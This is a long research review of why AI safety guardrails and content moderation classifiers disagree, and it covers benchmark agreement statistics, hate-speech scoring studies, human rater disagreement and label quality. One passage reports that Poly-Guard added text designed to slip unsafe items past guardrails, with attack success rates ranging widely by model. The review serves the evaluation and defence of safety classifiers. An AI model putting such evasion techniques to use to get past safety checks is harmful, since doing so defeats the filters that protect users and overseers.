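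*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer et al., 2026) ran classifiers from four safety benchmarks on the same replies. Most pairs had a kappa below 0.20, and the highest was 0.38. One classifier detects refusals, another detects successful attacks, and the other two detect toxic or hateful language. Polite instructions for building a weapon would be a successful attack but not toxic, so two of these classifiers can disagree even when both are correct. The low kappas are a reason not to treat the benchmarks' scores as interchangeable, but they provide little evidence about how accurately each classifier detects what it is meant to detect.

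### Hate speech scores from seven systems

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on about 1.3 million synthetic sentences. Two were the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Four were general chatbots: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The seventh was Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit.

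The researchers built each sentence from a template, such as "All [group] are a plague on society", and sometimes added a call to action. They used 125 groups, including Christians, refugees, single parents and anti-vaxxers. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences and smaller sets of positive and neutral ones. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so when one system scores two groups differently, the group's name must be the cause.

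Average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 to 0.943. The table shows five of the systems, with the score at which each began to flag content.

| System | Average score | What the score measures | Where flagging begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | Confidence | 0.629 |
| Mistral Large | 0.797 | Severity, as rated by a chatbot | About 0.4 to over 0.6, depending on the group |
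| OpenAI endpoint | Between 0.58 and 0.71 | Confidence | About 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | Severity, as rated by a chatbot | Varies by group; near 0 for some slurs |
| Perspective API | 0.514 | Toxicity | No yes-or-no label |

These averages are on different scales. The endpoints report confidence, which can be high even for mild abuse. The chatbots rated each sentence from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "moderate" and 10 meant "extreme" hate speech, so their scores measure severity. Perspective scores toxicity, which includes rudeness that targets no group.

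The fairest comparison is among the four chatbots, which all answered the same prompt. Their averages ranged from 0.569 to 0.797, a spread about half as wide as that across all seven systems. Prompt wording and random variation probably don't explain the gap, because each chatbot was highly consistent with itself (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9) in a preliminary test with ten different prompts.

Even two guardrails' confidence scores may not be comparable. *POLY-GUARD*, a test of 19 guardrails, compared only final labels, partly because Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw no clear evidence that guard models' probabilities are calibrated. In a calibrated system, about 80% of items scored 0.8 would be unsafe.

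Whether an endpoint flags a sentence depends on its threshold as well as the score. Neither OpenAI nor Mistral documented its endpoint's threshold, so Fasching and Lelkes inferred both from the results. OpenAI's endpoint would flag a sentence that scored 0.5, while Mistral's would pass it. OpenAI's lower threshold partly offsets its lower scores, so the two endpoints' labels may differ less than their average scores suggest.

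The researchers fitted curves to estimate the score at which each chatbot became more likely than not to flag a sentence. This decision boundary varied with the group the sentence was about. Claude and GPT-4o flagged almost every sentence containing certain slurs, whatever score they gave it. As a result, GPT-4o had some of the lowest boundaries, even though its average score makes it look lenient. Mistral Large's boundary was about 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians. Its boundary for anti-Black slurs was above 0.6, but that estimate is less reliable because the model often refused to score sentences with slurs.

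Comparing scores for different groups within one system avoids the problem that systems may use different scales. OpenAI's endpoint gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814, but the same sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.417, barely above its threshold. Mistral's endpoint averaged 0.970 for Christians and 0.943 for "woke people". A platform's choice of endpoint would therefore matter much more for abuse of "woke people" than for abuse of Christians.

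Fasching and Lelkes also looked for false positives among the positive sentences. For those without slurs, most systems' scores averaged below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Because these are average scores, they do not show how many harmless sentences each system would block.

The clearest conflict concerned praise for extremists. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. At their respective thresholds, Mistral would flag these sentences and OpenAI would pass them. The study treats Mistral's result as a false positive because the sentences are friendly, but a platform that bans praise of hate groups would consider it correct. Scores were similarly split on slurs in friendly sentences. For several anti-Black slurs, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those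 of OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.018 to 0.142.

The study does not report how often the systems' yes-or-no labels conflicted, so its figures cannot be compared with the kappa values above. Its template sentences also lack the context and coded language of real abuse, and newer models have replaced several of the systems it tested. The results are strong evidence that these systems treated identical sentences differently, but weak evidence of how often current products would do so on real traffic.

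### How similar accuracy hides disagreement

Two guardrails with the same accuracy can disagree often or never, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If each labels 80 of 100 items correctly, they agree on all 100 when they make the same 20 mistakes and disagree on 40 when none of their mistakes overlap.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 tests of five commercial services: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective API, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. One of the four datasets was ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written statements that express prejudice without slurs. The researchers used 7,800 of its statements, half of them hateful. Google and Perspective had almost the same accuracy but reached it in different ways.

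| | Google | Perspective | Smallest possible share with opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.7% | 61.6% | – |
| Hateful statements flagged | 64.5% | 24.6% | 39.9% |
| Harmless statements flagged | 39.1% | 1.2% | 37.9% |

The last column is the difference between the two services' flag rates. If Google flags 64.5% of the hateful statements and Perspective flags 24.6%, then Google must flag at least 39.9% that Perspective passes. Across the whole set, the two services gave opposite verdicts on at least 39% of statements, so their kappa was at most about 0.24. The disagreement may be larger, because Perspective may also have flagged statements that Google passed.

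Part of this gap comes from Perspective's threshold. Hartmann and colleagues also report AUC, the chance that a service scores a randomly chosen hateful statement above a randomly chosen harmless one. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 83%, far above its accuracy, so it often ranked statements correctly but scored the hateful ones too low to flag. A lower threshold would have caught more of them. Google's AUC was only 65%, so changing its threshold would help less.

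The paper lists OpenAI's accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3%, but the error rates it reports imply about 81%. The figures for Google and Perspective are consistent. The services define their categories differently, so the researchers chose the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. Some of the measured disagreement may come from that matching.

Two models with similar F1 scores can disagree even more than two with similar accuracy. On Poly-Guard's legal items, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 62.2 and recall of 86.6%, while MD-Judge 2 had an F1 of 65.6 and recall of 49.7%. Kang and colleagues say that safe and unsafe items are about equal in number, so these scores imply that Llama Guard 2 flagged about 90% of the safe items and MD-Judge 2 about 2%. Given these rates and the difference in recall, the two models must have given opposite verdicts on more than half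 of the items.

Differences between two guardrails in separate categories can also offset each other, leaving their overall accuracy similar. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, scored 14 open models on 79,331 samples. Two of them, EthicalEye and GuardReasoner, had overall accuracies of 62.1% and 62.8%. EthicalEye caught 18.6% of the violent items and 92.3% of the profane ones, while GuardReasoner caught 87.7% and 18.9%. The two models therefore gave opposite verdicts on at least 69% of the violent items and 73% of the profane ones.

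High agreement can come from shared mistakes. When Hartmann and colleagues swapped the names of majority and minority groups in otherwise identical sentences, all five services tended to give higher hate scores to sentences that mentioned LGBTQIA+ people. All five also missed a lot of hate speech that avoided slurs. If two services wrongly flag the same harmless sentence about gay people, that counts as agreement and raises kappa.

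### What the answer keys measure

Poly-Guard has the widest spread of scores in these studies. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 safety policies from fields such as finance, law and social media, and had language models write over 100,000 examples that broke or followed the rules. On finance, IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) had a recall of 86.0%, compared with 0 for Azure Content Safety, the smaller ShieldGemma and OpenAI's older text moderation model.

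Azure's four main harm categories do not cover a polite request for help with money laundering, so its recall of 0 on financial crime does not show that it misses content it is meant to detect. Its "safe" verdict was correct under its own categories, although Poly-Guard's answer key marks it wrong. The same difference in coverage may explain why Bedrock Guardrails caught 79.7% of unsafe cybersecurity items and Azure caught 1.8%.

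Coverage can also differ between versions of the same guard model. On items based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Llama Guard 2 had a recall of 60.2% and Llama Guard 4 had 3.4%. Llama Guard 4 did better on social media messages, at 54.8% compared with 36.3%.

Poly-Guard also tested unsafe items that five leading guardrails had all flagged, after adding text designed to get them past the guardrails. These attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time against WildGuard and 92.8% of the time against Granite Guardian (5B). Guardrails that agree on ordinary text may therefore disagree when someone is trying to evade them.

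Harsh and colleagues' answer key depends heavily on another guardrail, Perspective API. About 85% of their samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of web text scored by Perspective. They labelled a sample unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5, so for most of the test, "accuracy" means agreement with Perspective at that threshold. They also averaged Perspective's score for each prompt with its score for the text that followed, although they tested the guard models on prompts alone.

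Moving that threshold changes the results even though the guard models' verdicts stay the same. At 0.3, the key marks 91% of the samples as unsafe, and Qwen3Guard (4B) has a precision of 96.5%. At 0.7, the key marks 24% as unsafe, and the same verdicts have a precision of 33.8%. The order of the leading models stayed the same, which supports the study's ranking on this dataset but not its percentages.

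Recall ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3Guard to 15.8% for MetaHateBERT, a hate speech classifier. Harsh and colleagues conclude that guard models with low recall, such as Llama Guard 4 at 33.3%, are dangerously conservative about flagging. Llama Guard 4 flagged over 90% of the prompts from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of plainly harmful requests, but only 22% of the unsafe items from RealToxicityPrompts, many of which contain insults or swearing. Llama Guard has no category for profanity, so much of its low score may reflect a policy narrower than the one behind the reference labels.

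Qwen3Guard's first place also depended on the researchers' decision to count its "controversial" label as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have raised precision from 68.8% to 89.1%, but cut recall from 84.0% to 46.8% and moved the model to tenth place. Even with "controversial" counted as unsafe, Qwen3Guard flagged only 55% of the 154 StrongREJECT prompts, while WildGuard flagged all 154.

Human labels can be doubtful too, so a service may be right when it disagrees with them. Two members of Hartmann's team reviewed about 2,000 of the services' apparent mistakes on two datasets. Depending on the service, they judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not. They were unsure about a further 9% to 18%.

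Artificial Analysis scored each guardrail on 7,232 prompts from three datasets and averaged its F1 scores across the datasets, but did not measure agreement between guardrails. Its partner NVIDIA makes several of the tested models, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently and publishes every prompt it used.

Those prompts show that the guardrails did not all apply the same policy. One NVIDIA model used NVIDIA's own list of 23 categories, which includes "profanity" and "immoral/unethical". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy from the user, so Artificial Analysis wrote one that covered nine kinds of harm and did not ban swearing. Artificial Analysis also gave ShieldGemma a single broad rule that went beyond the four categories Google advertises. A harmless message with a swear word could therefore be unsafe under the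 NVIDIA model's instructions but safe under gpt-oss-safeguard's.

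## How far do people agree on what is unsafe?

People gave the same verdict on about 82% of items in BeaverTails, a dataset used to train several guard models. On deliberately provocative chatbot conversations, agreement was only a little better than chance. Developers train guardrails on human labels and testers score guardrails against them, so a verdict that counts as a mistake may be the one other people would have given.

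### The labels behind guard models

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, had more than 70 crowdworkers label pairs of questions and chatbot answers. The workers judged each pair as a whole and marked it safe only if it carried no risk in any of 14 categories. A question about making illegal drugs could be part of a safe pair if the chatbot declined to help. On average, 3.34 workers labelled each pair, and they agreed 81.68% of the time. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so if the 81.68% is agreement between two workers, kappa is about 0.63. Workers agreed only 60.91% of the time when they compared answers to the same question and chose the less harmful one, where guessing would give about 50%.

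In a smaller version of BeaverTails, only one worker labelled each pair. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model of the same name that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They took 27,186 of its 127,544 training examples from the smaller version. They tested it on 3,021 BeaverTails pairs, exactly the number left in the smaller version after removing the training examples, so each test label probably also comes from one worker.

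Single labels limit how high a test score can go. If every pair has a right answer and workers make independent mistakes at the same rate, two workers who agree 82% of the time must each be right about 90% of the time. A perfect guardrail would match only about 90% of the labels, and its F1 score would be about 91. GuardReasoner's largest version scores 87.6 on this test, and BeaverDam, a guard model trained on BeaverTails, scores 89.9. Under these assumptions, the test can hardly show whether a new model is better than these two.

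Agreement is also moderate on difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset created for WildGuard. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts that a strong guard model had apparently misclassified. They rated harm on a four-point scale, and kappa was 0.55 after the researchers reduced the scale to two labels. The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, so agreement across the whole dataset is probably higher.

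### Agreement depends on the question

Three 2026 studies asked raters more than one question about the same AI behaviour. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* compared three pairs of raters on chatbot replies. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* used two raters with research experience in language technology. *AgentBoundary* collected ratings of agents that use tools.

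| Study | What raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* | Explicit refusal | Kappa 0.74 to 0.82 |
| | Real help or cautious, partial help | Kappa 0.49 to 0.61 |
| | Intent, scored in five fields | Kappa 0.08 to 0.25 |
| *Detecting Is Not Resolving* | Whether the reply supports a dangerous action | Kappa 0.66 |
| | Whether the reply admits that the evidence conflicts | Kappa 0.71 |
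| *AgentBoundary* | Risk of the agent's tool calls, from 0 to 3 | 91.5% raw agreement |
| | Helpfulness, from 0 to 3 | 49.6% raw agreement |

Raters agreed most on whether the chatbot had refused, which they could see in the text, and least on intent, which they had to infer. The raw percentages for agents include agreement by chance, so they are not comparable with the kappas.

### A hundred raters per conversation

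Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item, too few to show how opinion divides. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and other policy violations. A "yes" to any question made that rater's overall rating "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

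In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement among the 104 remaining raters. Alpha ranged from 0.145 to 0.215 among raters of the same age group, gender or race, and from 0.159 to 0.189 between each of these groups and everyone else. With this mix of ratings, an alpha of 0.17 means that two raters agreed on a little under 60% of conversations, compared with just under 50% by chance.

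The scoring rule probably lowered agreement, because two raters could agree on 15 of the 16 questions and still end up with different overall ratings. Prabhakaran and colleagues also suspect that alpha corrects too heavily for the larger number of safe ratings, and they found much higher agreement when they used other measures. But "safe" outnumbered "unsafe" by only about two to one, so that correction is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

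Google researchers later ran a similar study of AI-generated images, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and at least 20 raters judged each of 1,000 images together with the prompt that produced it. Reliability was again low, at 0.24, but would probably be higher for a typical sample, because the researchers deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier reviewers.

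### Disagreement between groups

In one DICES conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when the user returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 61 raters called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racist violence in America explains the difference, in which case clearer instructions might not remove it.

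Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so few others are likely to divide groups as sharply. Across DICES, Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant pattern by age or gender alone, but some combinations of race and gender stood out. White men agreed with one another more than with other raters, largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Alpha was 0.218 among White men and 0.073 among Asian women. Few of the differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for the many comparisons they had made.

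Average differences were also small in the image study. If a Black rater and a White rater judged the same image, the chance that the Black rater would find it more harmful was 57%, where 50% would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the chance was 55%. Both figures fell, to 53% and 52%, when raters estimated how harmful other people would find the image. The measured gap between groups therefore depends on whether raters are asked about harm to themselves or to others.

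Small average differences can still change individual verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one ethnic group and compared them with panels of everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that the other panels would probably pass.

Bias was also the type of harm that existing safety checks missed most. Rastogi and colleagues compared their diverse raters with reviewers trained in safety policy and with two guard models, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three checks often passed biased images that the diverse raters found harmful, though the trained reviewers and LlavaGuard did better on explicit and violent images. The three checks unanimously rated 51% of all images as safe, but only 9% as unsafe.

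### Random error and ambiguous instructions

Homan and colleagues tried to separate the sources of disagreement statistically, using 252 raters and 1,340 conversations from DICES. A model given only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%.

Group differences may still matter despite the small increase. Once a model accounts for how strict each rater is, adding the rater's age or race explains little more, even if age or race helps explain that strictness. The added factors explained 28% on their own, but they include the collection phase, which made the largest difference to ratings and involved different conversations as well as different people. These data are therefore not enough to isolate how much disagreement comes from group membership.

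The remaining 40% is also a mixture. Some of it is probably carelessness, and some is a rater's reaction to a particular conversation. Researchers would need each rater to judge the same conversation twice to separate the two.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, took a different approach to DICES. They first had a language model mark which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as "model: changing the subject". They then fitted simple rules that predicted when each rater would answer "unsafe", and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. The differences fell into three groups:

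- **Mistakes.** Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.
- **Ambiguous instructions.** Some thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject or ask a friendly follow-up question after a harmful remark. The experts called such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.
- **Different values.** In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about nature before mentioning Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older raters to call this unsafe.

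The flat-Earth example could also belong in the second group, because the dispute is about whether changing the subject is enough. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and values are often hard to separate, since clarifying a rule means choosing whose view it should follow. They do not estimate how much disagreement each source causes.

### What majority voting removes

A majority vote turns several ratings into one label, and the finished dataset contains only that label. For the lynching conversation, the majority label is "unsafe", but if a project drew three people at random from the 96 who gave a definite answer, the majority would say "safe" about 30% of the time. The make-up of the panel matters even more. Three of the study's Black raters would produce an "unsafe" majority about 79% of the time, and three of its White raters about 29%.

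For most demographic groups, Oesterling and colleagues found rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A guard model trained on majority labels would not learn these rules. The researchers suggest adding them to the majority's rules, so that a concern from any group counts. Because this method can only add reasons to flag content, a group that found the majority too strict could not loosen the guardrail, and more harmless conversations would be flagged.

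In DICES, the label from Google's safety experts differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. Only the experts chose "unsafe" for 30% of conversations, and only the crowd's majority did for 4%. Guardrail developers would therefore get a much stricter training set from these experts than from this crowd.

Combining datasets can hide disagreement in the same way. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the labels from more than 55 datasets to "harmful" or "harmless". A language model checked whether each label matched its written explanation, and people checked samples. These checks can catch a label that contradicts its explanation, but a single label cannot show whether the original raters disagreed.

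Developers can instead train on the full spread of ratings. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first trains the model to predict the share of raters who would choose each label, so the lynching conversation would be labelled "59% unsafe, 34% safe" rather than "unsafe". The second, from a 2022 study by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, trains one shared network with a separate output for each rater. This preserves the raters' differences until the system makes a prediction, when it can combine them. Aroyo and colleagues report that this improved performance on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech.

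A product's developers would still have to decide whether to show a reply that 40% of people would call unsafe. Training a guardrail on the spread of ratings lets them make that decision openly and change it later. But the percentage describes the raters the project hired, who may differ from the product's users.

### Correcting the labels

Liu and colleagues tested whether some of GuardReasoner's apparent mistakes were errors in the benchmarks. Three people with master's degrees relabelled a sample of items on which the model disagreed with the original label. They could see the model's verdict and explanation. They agreed with one another on 93.8% of the items, and a majority vote settled the rest. With the new labels, the largest version's average F1 across three tasks rose from 84.1 to 91.0.

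This increase is weak evidence that the original labels were wrong. The reviewers saw only GuardReasoner's apparent mistakes, so a new label could raise its score but never lower it. Nobody reviewed the wrong labels that matched its verdicts. The explanations may also have persuaded the reviewers, who saw no argument for the other side.

Other models gained much less from the same corrections. The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts, first as an average over six datasets and then on OpenAI's moderation dataset alone.

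| Model | Six datasets, original | Six datasets, corrected | OpenAI dataset, original | OpenAI dataset, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 81.1 | 89.9 | 72.0 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 78.0 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.5 | 69.4 | 79.7 | 77.7 |

On OpenAI's dataset, the corrections moved GuardReasoner from last to first of the three. In a fairer test, reviewers would relabel a random sample without seeing any model's verdict.

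Some developers let a model correct the labels. For *Protect* (2025), a guardrail for businesses, a larger "teacher" model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly from "failed" to "passed". The researchers describe these changes as corrections of false positives, but the 21% measures how often the teacher disagreed with the original labels. People would need to check a sample to establish which was right.

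A label can also look wrong because it measures something different from the verdict it is compared with. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined cases where a policy-based guardrail's verdict differed from the BeaverTails label. Most of these differences arose because BeaverTails labels apply to the question and answer together, or because the harm categories did not match. Under BeaverTails' rules, a harmful request followed by a refusal is safe, while many other datasets would label the request harmful. Changing the BeaverTails label to "unsafe" would change what it measures.

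Wrong labels may matter less in training than in testing. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a small guard model's F1 score fell by only 0.81 points for every 10% of its training labels that the researchers corrupted, and was 80.56 with 30% corrupted. A model can average out scattered errors, but if the raters share a consistent preference, the model would learn that preference as if it were part of the policy.

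### Do language models agree with people?

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheaper than human raters, and people mostly accept the models' labels on clear cases. *BabelSafe* (2026) had ten people check each model-made label across 13 language settings while they could see the relevant safety rule. Their individual judgements matched the label 88.1% of the time for simple starting queries, but only 72.6% for chatbot replies written to fall near the edge of the policy. Overall agreement was 81.6%, about the same as between workers on BeaverTails, although the tasks were different.

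Model judges can agree with one another more than people do. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* compared how three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) judged whether conversations showed harmful intent. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed among themselves on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, and the models on 84. For harassment, the figures were 43 and 38. The models may have applied the definition more carefully, or they may give similar verdicts because they were trained similarly. The researchers examined the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found that the people made systematic mistakes, such as judging a conversation by how harmful it looked on the surface.

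Smaller models are less consistent. Oesterling and colleagues had five models from the GPT-4o and Qwen families label BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons. Each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers. From this, the researchers estimate that relabelling the 30,000-item version of BeaverTails with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people would disagree as often as the models did, and that the rate for this one category holds for the whole dataset.

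Models also make systematic mistakes. The raters for *Detecting Is Not Resolving* were told to treat discussion of a risk as safe unless the reply recommended or normalised the dangerous action. The paper reports that automated judges consistently failed to make this distinction.

Asking a model to imitate a particular group has had limited success. Rastogi and colleagues gave a small Gemma model (4 billion parameters) the same instructions as their human raters. Its scores barely correlated with theirs (0.02, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). Telling it to answer as, for example, an Asian woman of a certain generation raised the correlation to about 0.23. Larger models might do better.

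Tests of model judges can also exaggerate how often the models agree with people. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with AI companions, one researcher labelled only conversations that at least four of six models had flagged, then revised the labels while looking at the models' predictions. The benchmark therefore leaves out anything that most of the models missed, and seeing the predictions may have led the researcher to agree with the models more often.

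### Error or information?

The best argument for treating disagreement as error starts from a guardrail's purpose, which is to apply its owner's policy. Raters who judge the user's message instead of the reply have done the wrong task, so their answers aren't useful evidence about values. The gap between people and models is large on non-violent crime and small on harassment, which suggests that some human disagreement comes from difficulty in applying a definition. On this view, keeping every rating would preserve many mistakes, and the first step should be to give raters better instructions and training.

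The best argument for keeping disagreement is that some of it comes from people who understood the task. Black and White raters could read the lynching conversation equally carefully and still reach different verdicts. Training everyone to give the experts' answer would raise kappa without showing that the experts were right. In the image study, reviewers trained in safety policy missed many images that other people considered biased.

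A company that wants to know whether its guardrail follows a written rule needs raters who apply that rule consistently, and should treat their disagreements as errors until it has checked the wording. If it is still deciding what the rule should be, it needs to know who would object, which a majority label doesn't show. To find out whether a disagreement comes from unclear wording or from different views of what is unsafe, the company could clarify the rule and ask the same people again. If they now agree, the wording was probably at fault, but if the same people remain on opposite sides, the company has to choose between their views.

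## Why do the labels differ, and do they stay the same over time?

Two guardrails can give the same content different labels for five reasons. One may lack a category for the content (coverage), define the category differently (boundary), or judge something else, such as the topic instead of the reply (object). It may also need a higher score before it flags the content (threshold), or make a mistake (error). A shared written policy removes only some of these differences. In a 2026 experiment, the two models that agreed most had the same policy but still gave different labels to about a fifth of the posts that a social network had already moderated. Labels also change over time, sometimes without an announcement.

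### From a concept to a verdict

A guardrail's makers have to turn the idea of harm into something a classifier can detect, which leaves far more room for choice than measuring a person's height. Jacobs and Wallach point out that even measuring height involves choices. Shoes and hair don't usually count, though they affect how much room someone needs, and standing height may matter less than sitting height for a person who uses a wheelchair.

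Wallach and colleagues illustrate their four levels of measurement with text that demeans social groups. The people designing the measurement first choose the groups and write down what counts as demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They decide how to combine these signs into a measurement, for instance by counting them. They then build an instrument, such as a classifier or a set of guidelines for human annotators, and apply it to real text. Finally, they check whether the results mean what they should.

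Two companies that followed these steps could disagree about one sentence in any of the five ways:

- **Coverage:** only one company has the group on its list.
- **Boundary:** both list the group, but only one counts comparisons with objects.
- **Object:** one counts a demeaning phrase wherever it appears, and the other ignores it when the writer is quoting it to condemn it.
- **Threshold:** one flags a text after a single comparison, and the other after three.
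- **Error:** one company's classifier misses a comparison that its own definition includes.

The written definition should settle coverage, boundary and object, while threshold and error are properties of the instrument. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about how to calculate fairness are really about what fairness means, and therefore about values. The same applies to many disputes about a guardrail's categories and boundaries.

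A product's public definition can also differ from the instructions given to its annotators. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports this about Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. The public definition says a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave the discussion. The annotators' instructions required only one of these two conditions. The classifier therefore learned a broader definition of toxicity than the one published for its users.

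### How to tell the causes apart

| Cause | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Coverage | One guardrail passes even blatant examples of a category, and its documentation doesn't list that category |
| Boundary | Both flag blatant examples but split on a particular type, such as stereotypes, and giving both the same definition removes the split |
| Object | The verdicts split when a refusal follows a harmful request, but match when the chatbot complies |
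| Threshold | Both rank the items in nearly the same order, and only the stricter guardrail flags items that the other passes |
| Error | A guardrail contradicts its own definition, or changes its verdict when a tester changes a detail that the definition treats as irrelevant |

The published categories of OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Llama Guard 4 differ in coverage. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 has categories for defamation and for false information about elections, which OpenAI's endpoint lacks. OpenAI's endpoint has a harassment category, which includes hateful content about non-protected groups, such as chess players, according to its guide. Llama Guard 4 has no harassment category, and its hate category covers only protected characteristics such as race and religion.

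Guardrail systems also define similarly named categories differently. OpenAI's "violence" covers any content that depicts death, violence or injury. Llama Guard's "violent crimes" covers content that enables, encourages or excuses such crimes. A factual account of deaths in a battle therefore fits OpenAI's definition but not Llama Guard's.

Llama Guard can also check different parts of a conversation. Meta provides one template for checking the user's message, which leaves out the chatbot's reply, and another for checking the reply, which includes the user's message as context. Llama Guard can therefore label a request "unsafe" and the refusal that follows "safe", and both verdicts can be correct. OpenAI's check of tool calls covers the data sent to a tool and the results it returns, but not the tool's name or description. A guardrail that also checked descriptions could flag a harmful instruction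 in a description that OpenAI's check would miss.

A team needs scores to test for a threshold difference, and even a guard model that answers in words can supply them. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that developers can use the probability of the first token in the model's answer as a score for "unsafe" and apply their own threshold.

Testers can establish errors most easily by changing one irrelevant detail. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. If a long comment turned abusive after that point, the classifier never received the abuse, and the resulting low score could be mistaken for a different definition of abuse.

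One disagreement can have several causes. It makes sense to check coverage and object first, because the documentation often settles them without any testing.

### One policy, several models

If different definitions caused most disagreement, models with the same written policy should mostly agree. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, in four sets of 1,000:

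- random posts
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled
- unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones
- posts from verified organisations, such as news media and universities

Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's categories, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.81, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, along with 84% of the posts Bluesky had labelled, 35% of the lookalikes and none of the organisations' posts.

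The policy ran to about 3,000 words and had three parts. The first was short descriptions of 11 labels, including "rude", "threat" and a label for posts that need no moderation. The second was Bluesky's community guidelines, which give the reasons for its rules. The third was detailed rules about scope and exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers used rules from Hive, the company whose software assigns many of Bluesky's labels.

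When given the full policy, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had an agreement of 0.78 (Gwet's AC1) on the posts Bluesky had labelled. With 11 labels, AC1 subtracts little for chance agreement, so the two models must have chosen the same label for about 80% of these posts. Their agreement was higher on the other three sets, but those contain many more harmless posts, which raise AC1. Gemma and Qwen were the pair that agreed most, so 0.78 is closer to a best case than to an average.

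Many of the disagreements were between similar labels, such as "sexual" and "porn", and would not have changed whether Bluesky labelled the post. Others would have, such as the disagreement over the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma chose "threat", citing the policy's rule against promoting violence, while Qwen chose "safe", citing its rule that allows vigorous debate. A reader of the policy has to decide which rule applies.

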